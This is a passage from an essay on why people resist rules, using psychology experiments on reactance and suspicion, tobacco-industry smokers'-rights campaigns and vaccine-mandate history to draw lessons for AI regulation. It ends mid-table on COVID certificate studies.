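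If AI rules follow this pattern, a poll taken during the debate over a bill such as the FRONTIER Act would measure opposition near its peak, and the same rule would annoy fewer people a year after it took effect. But most of the experiments used imaginary rules, and Reynolds points out that they didn't account for trust in government. This is a serious gap for AI, because many anti-control messages are about whether officials deserve trust.

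A restriction also may not feel certain even after it becomes law. Laurin and her co-authors count a restriction as avoidable if it is temporary, incomplete, hard to enforce or at risk of repeal. Miami shoppers came to prefer phosphate detergents after a ban had taken effect, which fits their theory because shoppers could still drive to another county and buy some. AI rules have similar gaps. Someone who loses access to an American model can download a foreign one with open weights, if one is good enough. Suspensions under the July FRONTIER Act would be temporary and open to challenge in court. Such limits guard against abuse of power, but they also let people hope to escape the restriction, which seems to increase reactance. Opponents' promises to repeal a rule would have the same effect.

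Anger at a rule can also fade without people accepting it. Rosenberg and his co-authors note that people sometimes stop feeling reactance because they have given up on regaining their freedom. If protests fade after a government passes an AI law, people may have come to approve of the law, or they may have resigned themselves to it.

### Why suspicion needs only a beneficiary

People can dismiss a warning about AI because they think the speaker has something to gain, even if they don't feel that anyone has threatened their freedom. The marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright described the general process in 1994. Over their lives, people develop "persuasion knowledge", or beliefs about how and why others try to influence them. When they recognise an action as a tactic, they interpret it differently, so a shop assistant's compliment becomes a way to sell a jacket. Margaret Campbell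 and Amna Kirmani tested a similar case in 2000 and found that people thought a shop assistant was less sincere when the flattery came before the purchase than when it came after.

Suspicion is powerful partly because people otherwise take so much at face value. In 1967 Edward Jones and Victor Harris found that readers attributed an essay's opinions to its writer even when they knew someone else had chosen the writer's side. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) note that psychologists have repeated this result in many settings.

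Steven Fein, James Hilton and Dale Miller found that people are less likely to take a stated opinion as sincere when they suspect an ulterior motive. In an experiment published in 1990, participants read a student's essay that took one side of a controversy. Some learned that the student was following an instruction to argue for that side. Others learned that he had chosen it himself, but might have wanted to ingratiate himself with a professor who held the same view. The first group still tended to treat the essay as a guide to his real opinion. The second group was much less inclined to do so, although they had no proof that he was insincere. A second experiment, in which the possible motive was to avoid an unwanted job, had a similar result.

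Readers discounted the student's essay more when he had a possible motive for writing it than when they knew he had been ordered to write it. The suspicious readers stopped treating the essay as evidence of his beliefs, but they didn't conclude that he believed the opposite. A listener could respond in the same way to a developer who calls its own model too dangerous to release. If a critic points out that scarcity lets the developer charge more, the listener can ignore the warning without deciding that the developer is lying. Her belief in the danger then depends only on other evidence.

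In a 1966 study, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams asked participants to read an interview with either a convicted criminal or a prosecutor, who argued that the courts should have either more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was highly persuasive when he argued for stronger ones, because he was arguing against his own interest.

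An AI executive who asks for regulation gains credibility by seeming to argue against their own interests. The charge of regulatory capture undermines that credibility by suggesting that the executive would benefit from the rules. It can leave the executive with no credible position, because opposing rules looks greedy and supporting them looks like a trick. This reasoning is persuasive but weak, because a warning can be true even if the company issuing it profits, and the accuser may also profit from having no rules.

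Suspicion can also be overcome or fade with time. In later work, Hilton, Fein and Miller found that suspicious people think harder about someone's motives than trusting people do, and will draw firm conclusions once further information makes the rival motive less plausible. A developer might therefore regain some credibility if outside testers confirmed the danger, or if withholding the model clearly lost it money. Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss found in 1951 that an untrustworthy source made an article less persuasive at first, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later, apparently because people no longer connected the content with its source. Critics may therefore have to keep repeating an accusation of bad faith to sustain its effect.

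### Which rules provoke which response

Psychologists treat reactance and suspicion as different motives for resisting persuasion. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion*, a review of the field, lists threats to freedom and concern about deception separately. People experience reactance only when they expect to lose a freedom they value, but they can become suspicious whenever someone plausibly stands to benefit.

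Rules that bind a few AI developers should therefore arouse little reactance in most people, because hardly anyone will ever train a model with 10²⁶ operations or hire an auditor to check a safety plan. Laurin's infrequent drivers and the Americans who read about a ban in India were in a similar position, and neither group showed reactance. But people can easily find someone who benefits from the rules, such as a large company that can afford the audits or an official who gains power over the industry. Suspicion of motives is therefore a more likely response than reactance, and messages about regulatory capture fit these rules better than messages about lost freedom.

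Opponents of oversight can try to describe a developer's freedom as everybody's. The phrase "right to compute" does this, and comparing that right to press freedom or gun ownership links it to something people already value. Rosenberg and his co-authors report that people can feel reactance on behalf of others, though their physical response comes later than when they are threatened directly. This reactance is presumably strongest among people who identify with the developers, such as programmers who build on open models, though a rule about publishing weights may be a direct loss for them anyway.

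A user who loses a chatbot she relied on, or who must prove her identity to keep using it, knows exactly how the rule has affected her. Brehm's theory predicts a stronger reaction if nothing else can meet the same need, but Rosenberg and his co-authors say that researchers have barely tested this. The withdrawal of Fable therefore had more potential to arouse reactance than the limited launch of GPT-5.6, which most people had never used. Suspicion is easier to separate from reactance in the case of Mythos, because the general public never had access to lose but could still wonder what Anthropic gained by withholding it.

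Reactance can lead to suspicion of motives. Attacking the source of a threat is a way to restore a lost freedom, so an angry user may accuse a company of bad faith. The usual questionnaires also can't fully separate the two responses. One of Dillard and Shen's questions about threats to freedom, reproduced in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, is whether "the message tried to manipulate me". Someone who suspected a hidden motive but still felt free could easily say yes.

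Defenders of a rule still need to answer reactance and suspicion of motives differently. The standard remedies for reactance include softer wording and a reminder that the choice belongs to the reader, but a binding law can't honestly promise a choice. Its defenders can offer several ways to comply, or explain what society gains, as Granulo and his colleagues did. None of this would reassure someone who thinks the law exists to enrich OpenAI and wants to know who wrote it and who profits.

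Supporters of regulation can also use reactance. Rosenberg and his co-authors cite Florida's "Truth" campaign, which presented cigarettes as manipulative and made not smoking attractive. A campaign for AI oversight could similarly argue that AI developers are taking away the public's freedom by exposing people to risks they never agreed to.

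## How the tobacco industry argued from smokers' rights

Cigarette companies spent decades telling Americans that health rules threatened their freedom. Lawsuits by American states in the 1990s forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents, so researchers can study how the companies planned this message and compare what they told the public with what their executives and consultants told each other.

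### From doubt to liberty

At first the tobacco companies disputed that smoking was harmful. Two surgeons had linked it to lung cancer in 1939, and an article in a leading medical journal confirmed the link in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. In 1954 the heads of the biggest American companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm. Hill had convinced them to fund science rather than shun it, because they could use research to keep a controversy going and to reassure smokers. The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo describing the strategy.

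Casting doubt on the harms of smoking becomes less persuasive as evidence accumulates. An appeal to liberty avoids this problem because people can accept that cigarettes kill and still think adults have a right to smoke them. In the expectancy-value model, doubt lowers people's estimate of the harm, while an appeal to liberty increases the weight they give to freedom.

The companies kept disputing the health evidence after they began arguing from smokers' rights. *Tobacco industry smokers' rights publications* (Cardador, Hazan and Glantz, 1995) analysed a random sample of 58 issues of the industry's publications for smokers from 1987 to 1992, counting the sentences on each theme. Calls for political and social action came up most often, but the companies also used the publications to try to refute the evidence that second-hand smoke harms people. The number of these publications grew rapidly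 over the period.

Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, also promoted a gentler version of the argument, which it called "accommodation". The idea was that smokers and non-smokers could share a restaurant if the owner provided separate sections and good ventilation and everybody was polite. That made a law seem unnecessary and anyone who wanted one seem intolerant. A 2002 article by Dearlove, Bialous and Glantz describes how tobacco companies recruited restaurants and bars as allies by promoting accommodation and warning that a ban would drive customers away. But a 2003 review by Michelle Scollo and colleagues found that the best-designed studies showed no loss of business from smoke-free laws, and the US Surgeon General concluded in 2006 that ventilation and separate sections don't fully protect non-smokers.

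*The Power of a Frame* (Menashe and Siegel, 1998) compares how the tobacco industry and health advocates framed tobacco issues in front-page articles from *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* between 1985 and 1996. The industry appealed to values such as freedom, fairness and free enterprise. Health advocates relied heavily on medical facts, and Menashe and Siegel urged them to appeal to the same values as the industry. The study shows what the newspapers printed, which is only indirect evidence of what readers came to believe.

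### Turning smokers into a movement

An argument about smokers' rights sounds better from smokers than from a cigarette company. By the late 1980s the companies had lists of millions of smokers, collected partly through rebate coupons. They used these lists to send magazines, encourage petitions and letters, and help set up local groups. Bruce Samuels and Stanton Glantz studied the results in three Californian cities, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tobacco Firms Mimic Grass-Roots Foes, Study Says* (1991). In Beverly Hills, a restaurant association persuaded the city council to weaken a total ban on smoking in restaurants. In Los Angeles, a restaurant group with some tobacco money helped defeat a similar proposal. Sacramento passed its ordinance in 1990 despite the industry's opposition.

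The companies had more money than the health groups in all three cities, so money alone can't explain the different outcomes. Samuels and Glantz (1991) concluded that the health groups won when they committed serious time and resources, and that otherwise the industry won largely by default. In Sacramento, the American Lung Association had proposed the ordinance and worked to get it passed, whereas health charities did little in Los Angeles. Glantz was not a neutral observer. He told the newspaper that anyone studying lung cancer should study tobacco companies, just as anyone studying malaria should study mosquitoes. Three cities are also a small sample.

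The Tobacco Institute, the companies' trade association, disputed part of this account. Its vice president, Walker Merryman, said it had never hidden its involvement and hadn't started the smokers' groups. He said that smokers and business owners had asked for help and that the institute had given them literature, advice and sometimes money.

The National Smokers Alliance, which lasted from 1993 to 1999, was the largest of the American groups. The public relations firm Burson-Marsteller ran it with Philip Morris's money, according to *Burson-Marsteller and the National Smokers Alliance*, an article on SourceWatch, a wiki critical of corporate lobbying. The alliance paid for full-page newspaper advertisements, telephone marketing, canvassers and free phone lines, and said it was signing up thousands of smokers a week. *Consent and counter-mobilization* (2007), a history of the group, concludes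 that its efforts to weaken tobacco rules and taxes worked only in some campaigns.

Smokers were reluctant activists. For a 2007 article, *"We Will Speak as the Smoker"*, Elizabeth Smith and Ruth Malone examined internal industry documents about smokers' rights groups and noticed that the industry's politics could clash with its marketing. Cigarette advertisements showed smokers as confident and independent, but a rights group had to show them as people under attack. Most American smokers also tell pollsters they would like to quit, which makes it harder to rally them around a right to continue.

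Some of the industry's allies had their own principles and members. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) opposed employers who refused to hire smokers, arguing that what people do at home is their own business. *Should Employers Be Permitted not to Hire Smokers?* quotes a letter from Lewis Maltby, who worked on the issue for the ACLU. He said that Philip Morris had given the ACLU $75,000 a year for three years from 1988 for its work on workplace civil liberties, and that the ACLU had worked closely with the company on particular bills. The funding doesn't make the ACLU's argument wrong or insincere, and even tobacco control advocates disagreed about these hiring policies. *Smoking or My Job?*, a study of American news coverage of the policies, found that 29 of the 96 tobacco control advocates and experts who gave an opinion opposed them.

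### Whose freedom?

In 1978 the polling firm Roper warned the Tobacco Institute that concern about other people's smoke was the "most dangerous development" the industry had yet faced. Roper reasoned that the public might regard what a smoker does to himself as his own affair, but would see what he does to a non-smoker differently. The philosopher John Stuart Mill had made much the same distinction in 1859, when he argued that the state may restrict an adult's liberty only to prevent harm to others.

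In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama published evidence that second-hand smoke harms non-smokers. He had followed more than 90,000 non-smoking wives for 14 years, and those whose husbands smoked heavily died of lung cancer at about twice the rate of those whose husbands did not smoke. Later studies suggested a smaller increase, of about a quarter, for non-smokers who live with a smoker. In 1986 the Surgeon General concluded that second-hand smoke causes lung cancer in healthy non-smokers.

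Even a modest risk from secondhand smoke changed the argument, because people such as waitresses hadn't chosen to take it. Supporters of a ban could now say that smokers were the ones imposing on others. They no longer had to persuade voters that health mattered more than freedom, because both sides could appeal to freedom. *Why media representations of corporations matter for public health policy*, a review of research on media coverage, says the change from a "right to smoke" to a "right to breathe clean air" was key to winning public support for stronger laws. It also says the industry's earlier success in appealing to personal freedom and economic growth had delayed or weakened legislation.

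In the journal *Tobacco Control*, James Katz of Rutgers University argued that the anti-smoking movement should go further and make individual rights a central theme. He thought this would win over people who worried about government power or smokers' rights. He recognised that talk of rights might help the industry or confuse supporters, among other risks, but on balance he favoured it. The risk of helping the industry was real, because the right to breathe clean air gives no reason to stop someone from smoking alone in a garden. A movement that relied entirely on that right would have few arguments for cigarette taxes or plain packaging.

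### Naming the sponsor

The smokers' groups helped the industry partly by letting it stay in the background. Barry Fogel, who had led the Beverly Hills restaurant association, later wrote that the tobacco industry had organised the association and that he regretted taking part. Opponents of smoking rules then had to explain who they were as well as what they wanted.

In 1994, Philip Morris backed Proposition 188, a California ballot measure that looked like a new set of smoking restrictions but would have cancelled stricter local rules and prevented new ones. According to CancerNetwork's *New Tobacco Industry Strategy Is to Appear Anti-Tobacco, UCSF Study Concludes*, the company hired consultants to organise a front group and hid its sponsorship. Opponents told voters who was behind the measure, and about 71% voted against it. The vote fits the theory that exposing a message's hidden sponsor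 discredits the message, but opponents also explained what the measure would do, so nobody can tell how many voters turned against it because of its sponsor.

Exposure of the industry's role also reaches far fewer people than the original message. *Smoking or My Job?* found that the ACLU or other libertarian organisations appeared in 21.6% of the news items on hiring policies. The tobacco industry appeared in only 7.9%, although it had started and funded the ACLU's campaign for laws to protect smokers. Most readers of those stories would have read a civil liberties argument without learning that a cigarette company had helped to pay for it.

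Florida's "truth" campaign used an anti-control message to promote public health, presenting the tobacco industry as the manipulator. The state's health department launched it in 1998, and a foundation created under the tobacco companies' legal settlement with 46 states took it nationwide in 2000. Its advertisements quoted the industry's past statements and showed young people confronting it, rather than telling teenagers not to smoke. In one, a group piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters, one for each person tobacco kills in a day.

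CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates social programmes, describes two evaluations by Matthew Farrelly and colleagues. The first used annual surveys of about 50,000 school students to compare the country's 210 television markets, some of which carried more of the campaign's advertising than others. The researchers adjusted for cigarette prices, family background and other differences, and found that students in markets with more advertising were less likely to smoke. Youth smoking fell from 25.3% to 18.0% between 1999 and 2002. The researchers estimated that it would have fallen only to 19.6% without the campaign, so the advertisements accounted for about 22% of the decline, or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers.

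The second evaluation followed 8,904 adolescents from 1997 to 2004. Additional exposure equivalent to seeing the advertisements about 100 times was associated with a 20% lower risk of starting to smoke.

The advertising was not assigned at random, so the estimates depend on the researchers having accounted for everything else that differed between the markets. CrimeSolutions rates the campaign "promising" and advises caution. Cheryl Healton, who co-wrote the first study, also headed the foundation that ran the campaign. Still, smoking was less common where exposure was heavier, and youth smoking also fell faster in states that ran their own campaigns against the industry. In a 2002 study, Farrelly and colleagues found that young people who had seen Philip Morris's rival campaign, "Think. Don't Smoke", were more likely to say they might smoke. That campaign gave teenagers an order, which reactance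 theory predicts they might resist, and did not discuss the tobacco companies.

The campaign's own evaluators estimated that it caused less than a quarter of the decline in youth smoking. Cigarette prices rose sharply in the same period, partly because the companies passed on the cost of the settlement. The evaluations measured smoking, so they can't show whether the campaign made people more willing to accept regulation.

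### Living with a ban

In March 2004 Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in all enclosed workplaces, including pubs. *Reductions in tobacco smoke pollution and increases in support for smoke-free public places* (Fong, Hyland and colleagues, 2006) is based on telephone interviews with Irish smokers shortly before the law took effect and again eight to nine months after. It also draws on interviews with smokers in the United Kingdom, which had no such law yet, to help separate the law's effects from general trends. The main analysis covered 769 people in Ireland and 416 in the UK.

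| Among Irish smokers | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Support a total ban in workplaces | 43% | 67% |
| Support a total ban in restaurants | 45% | 77% |
| Support a total ban in pubs | 13% | 46% |
| Report smoking in pubs | 98% | 5% |

Smokers had the most to lose from the law, so these changes are more impressive than the same changes in the general public would be. Fong and colleagues also questioned the same people twice, rather than comparing two samples that might have differed from the start. But some people dropped out. The ITC Project, which ran the survey, lists 1,071 smokers in its first Irish round, about 300 more than the 769 in the analysis. If smokers who hated the law were less willing to be interviewed again, the real increase was smaller than the one reported.

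Most smokers still didn't support a total ban in pubs after the law, but 83% called the law as a whole "good" or "very good". Many of them must have accepted a law that went further than they would have chosen, which is closer to seeing it as legitimate than to supporting every part of it. Resignation also probably doesn't explain most of the change, because people who have merely given up fighting a law have no reason to praise it.

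The figures fit the pattern that Granulo and his colleagues later found across Europe, where opposition to smoking bans peaked before the bans took effect. But Irish smokers could also judge the ban from experience. Opponents had predicted trouble for pubs, and customers could see that people still went out, stepped outside to smoke and came home with cleaner clothes. Surveys of customers in Californian bars, which went smoke-free in 1998, also found that support grew after the law took effect.

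### Bans for a whole generation

The smokers' rights argument is stronger against a newer kind of law, the generational ban, which prohibits the sale of tobacco to anyone born after a certain date, for life. Second-hand smoke can't be the main justification for such a ban, because it covers even people who would only ever smoke alone. The ban also treats adults unequally. In 2050, a British shop will be able to sell cigarettes to a 42-year-old but not to a 40-year-old. Supporters of the ban answer that smoking is a poor example of free choice, because most smokers start in their teens, become addicted and later regret starting.

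New Zealand passed the first national ban of this kind in December 2022, for people born from 2009 onwards. The law would also have reduced the nicotine in cigarettes and cut the number of shops selling them by about 90%. A new coalition government repealed it in February 2024, before the main measures took effect. Ministers warned of a black market, and the finance minister said that tobacco tax revenue would help pay for tax cuts. The repeal is therefore weak evidence that the public had turned against the law in the name of freedom. It does show how vulnerable a rule is before it takes effect. Nobody in New Zealand had lived under the ban, so people had no chance to come to support it through experience, as they did with Ireland's.

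The UK has gone in the other direction. A Conservative government proposed a generational ban in October 2023, and critics in its own party, including former prime minister Liz Truss, attacked it as state intrusion. The bill lapsed when the government called an election, but Labour revived it, and the House of Commons backed it by 415 votes to 47 in November 2024. It became law in April 2026 (Partridge, 2026, *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*, Association of Directors of Public Health).

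Selling tobacco to anyone born on or after January 1, 2009 becomes illegal on January 1, 2027, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco*. Adults who buy tobacco for someone in that group will also commit an offence. The oldest people affected turn 18 on the day the ban starts, so the law takes away no right that anybody already has. Reactance theory suggests that this should make the law easier to accept than a ban on current smokers.

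YouGov polls for the campaign group Action on Smoking and Health (ASH) in the years before the law passed put support at roughly two thirds of adults. ASH supports the ban, and the adults polled may have found it easy to favour because it will never apply to them. *New year, new smokefree future*, which ASH published on December 1, 2026, cites a projection that smoking among people aged 14 to 30 will fall from 11.2% in 2023 to almost nothing by 2050. If that happens, few people under the ban will have a smoking habit to defend. Polls can't yet show how people under the ban feel about living with it.

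The industry's response has also changed. In *The crucial next stage of the Tobacco and Vapes Act*, Peter Nixon (2026), who runs Philip Morris International's business in the UK and Ireland, called the law a "step forward" in regulation. His company now sells other nicotine products as well as cigarettes, and has an interest in how the government writes the detailed rules for them.

### Where AI differs from tobacco

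Part of the tobacco case carries over to AI. Supporters of AI oversight say that a dangerous model threatens people who never chose to use it, much as smoke threatened waitresses. They can make this argument about bystanders from the start, while anti-smoking campaigners took decades to reach it. But their evidence is different. Epidemiologists could count deaths among smokers and smokers' wives. The catastrophes that bills such as the FRONTIER Act are meant to prevent haven't happened, so the case for prevention rests on forecasts and on tests of what models can do. Disputing a forecast is different from what the cigarette companies did, which was to dispute findings that their own researchers had privately accepted.

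AI is also much more useful than cigarettes. A country that gives up smoking loses a pleasure and some tax revenue but gains years of life. Holding back an AI model may also deprive a country of medical research, cheaper software or a tool that people rely on at work. The freedom to use AI therefore deserves more weight than the freedom to smoke, and opponents of a restriction can point to real losses.

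This difference makes it risky to expect support for AI rules to rise as it did in Ireland. Customers noticed the cleaner air on their first night in a smoke-free pub. People living under an AI rule might notice that a new model arrived late, but they couldn't see a cyberattack that the delay had prevented. The experiments on imagined taxes and driving bans suggest that opposition may soften anyway once a rule is in place, but it would be harder to win the additional support that comes from people enjoying the results.

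The tobacco industry was also more united than the AI industry is, though not completely. American cigarette companies jointly funded the Tobacco Institute and fought indoor smoking bans for years. But Philip Morris backed a 2007 bill to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco, according to SourceWatch's *Tobacco industry*. Critics alleged regulatory capture and called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" after the company's main brand, although health groups also wanted the regulation. In Europe, *Unpacking commercial sector opposition to European smoke-free policy* found no unified industry campaign against a European Union initiative on smoke-free places. Tobacco-related organisations sent in 35 submissions about the initiative, and health organisations sent 81.

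Exposing their sponsors hurt the smokers' rights groups because the money came from companies that profited from fewer rules. AI companies disagree more openly than tobacco companies did, and some ask for rules that others oppose. They have also funded both sides through super PACs, American political groups that can spend without limit on elections. A voter who learns this could come to distrust the supporters of oversight as much as its opponents.

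## How vaccine mandates became a question of freedom

A vaccine mandate requires people to have a vaccine, or withholds something such as a school place from those who refuse. Defenders usually argue, following Mill, that refusing can harm other people. *Coercion and Its Discontents*, a commentary on childhood mandates, adds the problem of free riders, who skip the vaccine and rely on everyone else's immunity. Supporters of smoke-free laws also appeal to the safety of bystanders, but those laws only restrict where people can smoke. Under a vaccine mandate, the government tells people to accept an injection or have their child injected, and some people have called that tyranny for about as long as governments have done it.

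### England's conscience clause

Parliament made smallpox vaccination compulsory for infants in England and Wales in 1853. In 1854, John Gibbs, who practised water cures, published a tract called *Our Medical Liberties*. Gibbs also claimed that vaccination didn't prevent smallpox and made people ill, so opponents made claims about both freedom and medicine from the start. *An ‘arsenal for the supply of ammunition for the defence of vaccination’* (Newsom Kerr, 2025) reports that many doctors thought it beneath them to reply.

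The movement grew after a second Act in 1867 tightened enforcement with prosecutions and fines. Courts could fine the same parents repeatedly and jail those who didn't pay. In the Midlands town of Leicester, prosecutions rose from 2 in 1869 to 1,154 in 1881. At least 80,000 people attended a demonstration there in 1885, where protesters hanged an effigy of Edward Jenner, the vaccine's inventor. Delegates came from more than fifty anti-vaccination leagues, and several councillors realised that the movement could cost them their seats, as Wessel (2020) recounts in *Leicester's Anti-Vaccination League*. Across England and Wales, the share of infants who missed the vaccine rose from under 5% in 1873 to about a third at the end of the century.

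Doctors mostly blamed propaganda for opposition to compulsory vaccination. Killick Millard, Leicester's medical officer, thought heavy-handed compulsion and the profession's arrogance were more likely causes. The historian Nadja Durbach has shown that prosecuting people who refused won the anti-vaccination movement much of its sympathy and membership.

Events in Gloucester suggest that people could accept the vaccine and still reject the law. The local authorities stopped prosecuting parents in 1887, and within a decade nearly 85% of the city's children were unvaccinated. Smallpox infected at least 1,981 people there in 1896 and killed 434. During the panic, the authorities resumed enforcement and a committee went door to door, performing nearly 35,000 vaccinations in two months in a city of 42,000. At the next election, anti-vaccination candidates won every contested seat on the city council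 and on the board that enforced the law.

By then a royal commission had endorsed vaccination but criticised the repeated fines and jail sentences, and had proposed an exemption for conscientious objectors, according to Indiana University Libraries' *United Kingdom*. Parliament largely followed its advice in 1898, allowing parents to avoid the penalty if they convinced a magistrate that they sincerely objected. Francis Bond, who ran the pro-vaccine Jenner Society, supported this conscience clause because he thought it would deprive the anti-vaccination movement of martyrs, while the trouble of applying would deter parents who were merely indifferent.

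At first he seemed to be right. *Class, Gender, and the Conscientious Objector to Vaccination, 1898–1907* (Durbach, 2002) reports that the authorities issued more than 200,000 certificates by the end of 1898. But that early rush presumably included many older children, and in 1899 only 3.5% of births led to an exemption. Vaccinations rose slightly for a few years. Then in 1907 Parliament let parents simply sign a declaration, which made avoiding the vaccine easier than having it. Exemptions rose from 6.3% of births that year to 25.7% in 1910, according to a minister's figures in Hansard (1911), the record of parliamentary debates. Infant vaccination fell from about 70% to 50% by 1912.

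The concession calmed the conflict. Donations to the National Anti-Vaccination League dropped after 1907, and an opponent joked that it was "suffering from the want of persecution". But Newsom Kerr notes that vaccination kept falling even as the League declined, which suggests that many parents had never been committed to either side. Vaccination had begun to fall before 1907, so the easier exemption probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The country avoided a disaster partly by luck, because the smallpox that circulated in the following decades was mostly mild.

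The effect of an exemption can therefore vary greatly with how much effort it takes to get. The 1898 clause let determined objectors opt out while keeping some pressure on everyone else to vaccinate. The 1907 version removed most of that pressure, which defeated most of the purpose of the mandate.

### From vaccine safety to civil rights

American states require children to have certain vaccines before they start school, and many allow exemptions for religious or personal beliefs. In December 2014 a measles outbreak began at Disneyland in California, and the state removed its personal belief exemption the following year. According to *Convergence on Coercion*, an analysis of how governments came to tighten childhood mandates, earlier and smaller outbreaks had not created the political momentum for such a change.

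Broniatowski, Jamison and colleagues (2020), in *Facebook Pages, the “Disneyland” Measles Outbreak, and Promotion of Vaccine Refusal*, studied how vaccine opponents argued. They collected more than 250,000 public posts, made between October 2009 and October 2019, from 204 Facebook pages that opposed vaccines. They first sorted the pages by theme, allowing a page to have more than one. According to The Communication Initiative's summary, 90 pages presented refusal as a civil liberty, and an overlapping group of 90 stressed safety and effectiveness. Conspiracy theories featured on 61 pages, alternative medicine on 16 and morality on 7. The researchers then tracked the number of posts and their topics month by month.

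Activity on the civil liberties pages jumped in January 2015, after the Disneyland measles outbreak; in April 2016, when the anti-vaccine film *Vaxxed* came out; and in January 2019, during another measles epidemic. Over the decade, the share of posts about safety fell and the share about civil liberties grew. After *Vaxxed*, though, the civil liberties pages carried more posts about the film and proportionally fewer about liberty. The 2019 increase was strongest on pages named after states, such as "Michigan for Vaccine Choice", which told followers how to vote on bills and which rallies to attend.

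David Broniatowski argued that a civil rights frame lets opponents "sidestep the science", in George Washington University's *Vaccine Opposition Online Uniting Around ‘Civil Liberties’ Argument* (2020). That helps a movement whose medical claims are mostly false. But two of the jumps coincided with outbreaks that led politicians to consider stricter laws, and people who expect to lose an exemption have an obvious reason to talk about freedom. The study can't distinguish a deliberate change of strategy from a response to events. It measured what the pages posted, so it can't show whether the posts changed anybody's mind.

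Surveys show a similar change among Republican voters. The Pew Research Center found that 79% of Republicans in 2019 thought public schools should require the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, but only 57% did in 2023. Democrats' views hardly changed. Time pointed out that Republicans' beliefs about the vaccine itself changed little over those four years. In terms of the expectancy-value model, they gave more weight to parental choice while their estimate of the vaccine's benefits stayed about the same. However, Pew interviewed different people each time, so some of the change could have come from people joining or leaving the party.

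### What compulsion does to willingness

Anger at compulsory vaccination might put people off vaccines that remain voluntary. Betsch and Böhm (2016), in *Detrimental effects of introducing partial compulsory vaccination*, tested this with 297 people in an online game that simulated two successive vaccination decisions with real incentives. The first vaccine was compulsory for 144 participants and voluntary for the other 153. The second was voluntary for everyone. Compulsion angered participants who already had a rather negative view of vaccination, and this reduced uptake of the second vaccine by 39%. Outside a game, Sprengholz and colleagues also found that reactance to COVID-19 mandates made Germans and Americans less inclined to get a flu vaccine, though the researchers measured intentions rather than actual vaccinations.

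In *Overcoming COVID-19 vaccination resistance when alternative policies affect the dynamics of conformism* (2021), Katrin Schmelz and Samuel Bowles compared the answers that 2,653 Germans gave to the same questions in spring and autumn 2020. Respondents were asked how far they would agree to be vaccinated if the government strongly recommended a vaccine but kept it voluntary, and how far they would agree if the government made it mandatory and checked compliance. Full agreement under a mandate fell from 44% to 28%, while support for voluntary vaccination held steady at about two thirds. New infections had risen about fifteenfold between the two surveys, which might have been expected to make a mandate more popular.

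Support for a mandate fell most among people who had lost trust in public institutions. Respondents who thought a mandate would restrict their freedom were much less willing to accept vaccination under one, but about as willing as others if it was voluntary. More altruistic people were more likely to support voluntary vaccination, but no more likely to support compulsory vaccination. Schmelz and Bowles suggest that people can stop thinking of vaccination as a favour to others when the law requires it. They may also take the requirement as a sign that the government doesn't trust them, or that nobody would choose the vaccine.

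Their model shows how such reactions could spread. Suppose people become more willing to have a vaccine as they see others having it. In an invented example, 30% of a population wants a voluntary vaccine before anyone has had it, and every additional 10% who get it persuade another 6.5%. Uptake would climb to about 86%, at which point everyone who wants the vaccine has had it (0.30 + 0.65 × 0.86 ≈ 0.86). Now suppose a mandate cuts the starting figure to 20%, and each additional 10% persuade only 5.5% because people are less influenced by a neighbour who had no choice. Willing uptake would stop at about 44%, and officials would have to compel everyone else. Schmelz and Bowles's own curves are also hypothetical, although their survey supports the assumption that a mandate makes fewer people willing.

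A third survey round in May 2021 showed more clearly how firm the opposition was. *Opposition to voluntary and mandated COVID-19 vaccination as a dynamic process* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2022) reports that only 3.3% of the 2,018 people who answered all three rounds opposed voluntary vaccination every time, while 16.5% consistently opposed vaccination under a mandate. Three quarters of the second group had been willing to have a voluntary vaccine at least once. An early mandate could therefore have turned people with passing doubts into committed opponents.

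By late July 2021, when about 73% of German adults had had a first dose, Schmelz and Bowles thought a mandate would have lost little goodwill among the rest, since it would have turned some undecided people against vaccination but won over almost as many. The harm from compulsion thus depended partly on when it was imposed, and may also depend on where. In *Enforcement may crowd out voluntary support for COVID-19 policies*, Schmelz (2020) found that Germans who had lived under state coercion in East Germany were less averse to enforced COVID-19 measures than West Germans.

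### Why certificates still raised uptake

In 2021 many governments required proof of vaccination to enter places such as restaurants. *COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Vaccine Uptake* (Karaivanov, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compares Canadian provinces that had just announced the rule with provinces that had not. Weekly first doses rose by more than 60% after an announcement, and by the end of October the rules had led to at least 790,000 extra first doses in Canada. The paper also estimates gains of 3 to 5 million first doses in France, around 6 million in Italy and around 3.5 million in Germany. Hitoshi Shigeoka, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2022) that he was surprised by how much the announcement increased vaccination before the rules took effect.

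Melinda Mills and Tobias Rüttenauer studied vaccine certificates in six countries by comparing each with a weighted mix of similar countries that had no certificate. *The barriers, facilitators and association of vaccine certificates on COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, a review of the research, reports that vaccinations in France and Italy began to rise 20 days before the rules started and that the effect lasted up to 40 days afterwards. The pair found no effect in Germany, where uptake was already about average. The review found that certificates raised uptake in 12 of 16 studies.

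*The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake, health outcomes* (Oliu-Barton et al., 2022) estimated larger effects over a longer period. In France, the share of people with at least one dose rose from 53.8% on the day of the announcement to 78.2% at the end of 2021. Without certificates, it would have reached an estimated 65.2%, so the policy added about 13 percentage points, or about half of the rise. The estimated gains were 9.7 points in Italy and 6.2 in Germany, where the effect became statistically significant only after the government extended certificates to workplaces in November.

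These results look like a contradiction of the experiments and surveys only if one treats them as measurements of the same thing.

| Research | Form of compulsion | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betsch and Böhm | One of two vaccines compulsory in a game | Uptake of the other, voluntary vaccine | Fell by 39% |
| Schmelz and Bowles | Hypothetical national mandate | Agreement with being vaccinated | Well below agreement with a voluntary vaccine |
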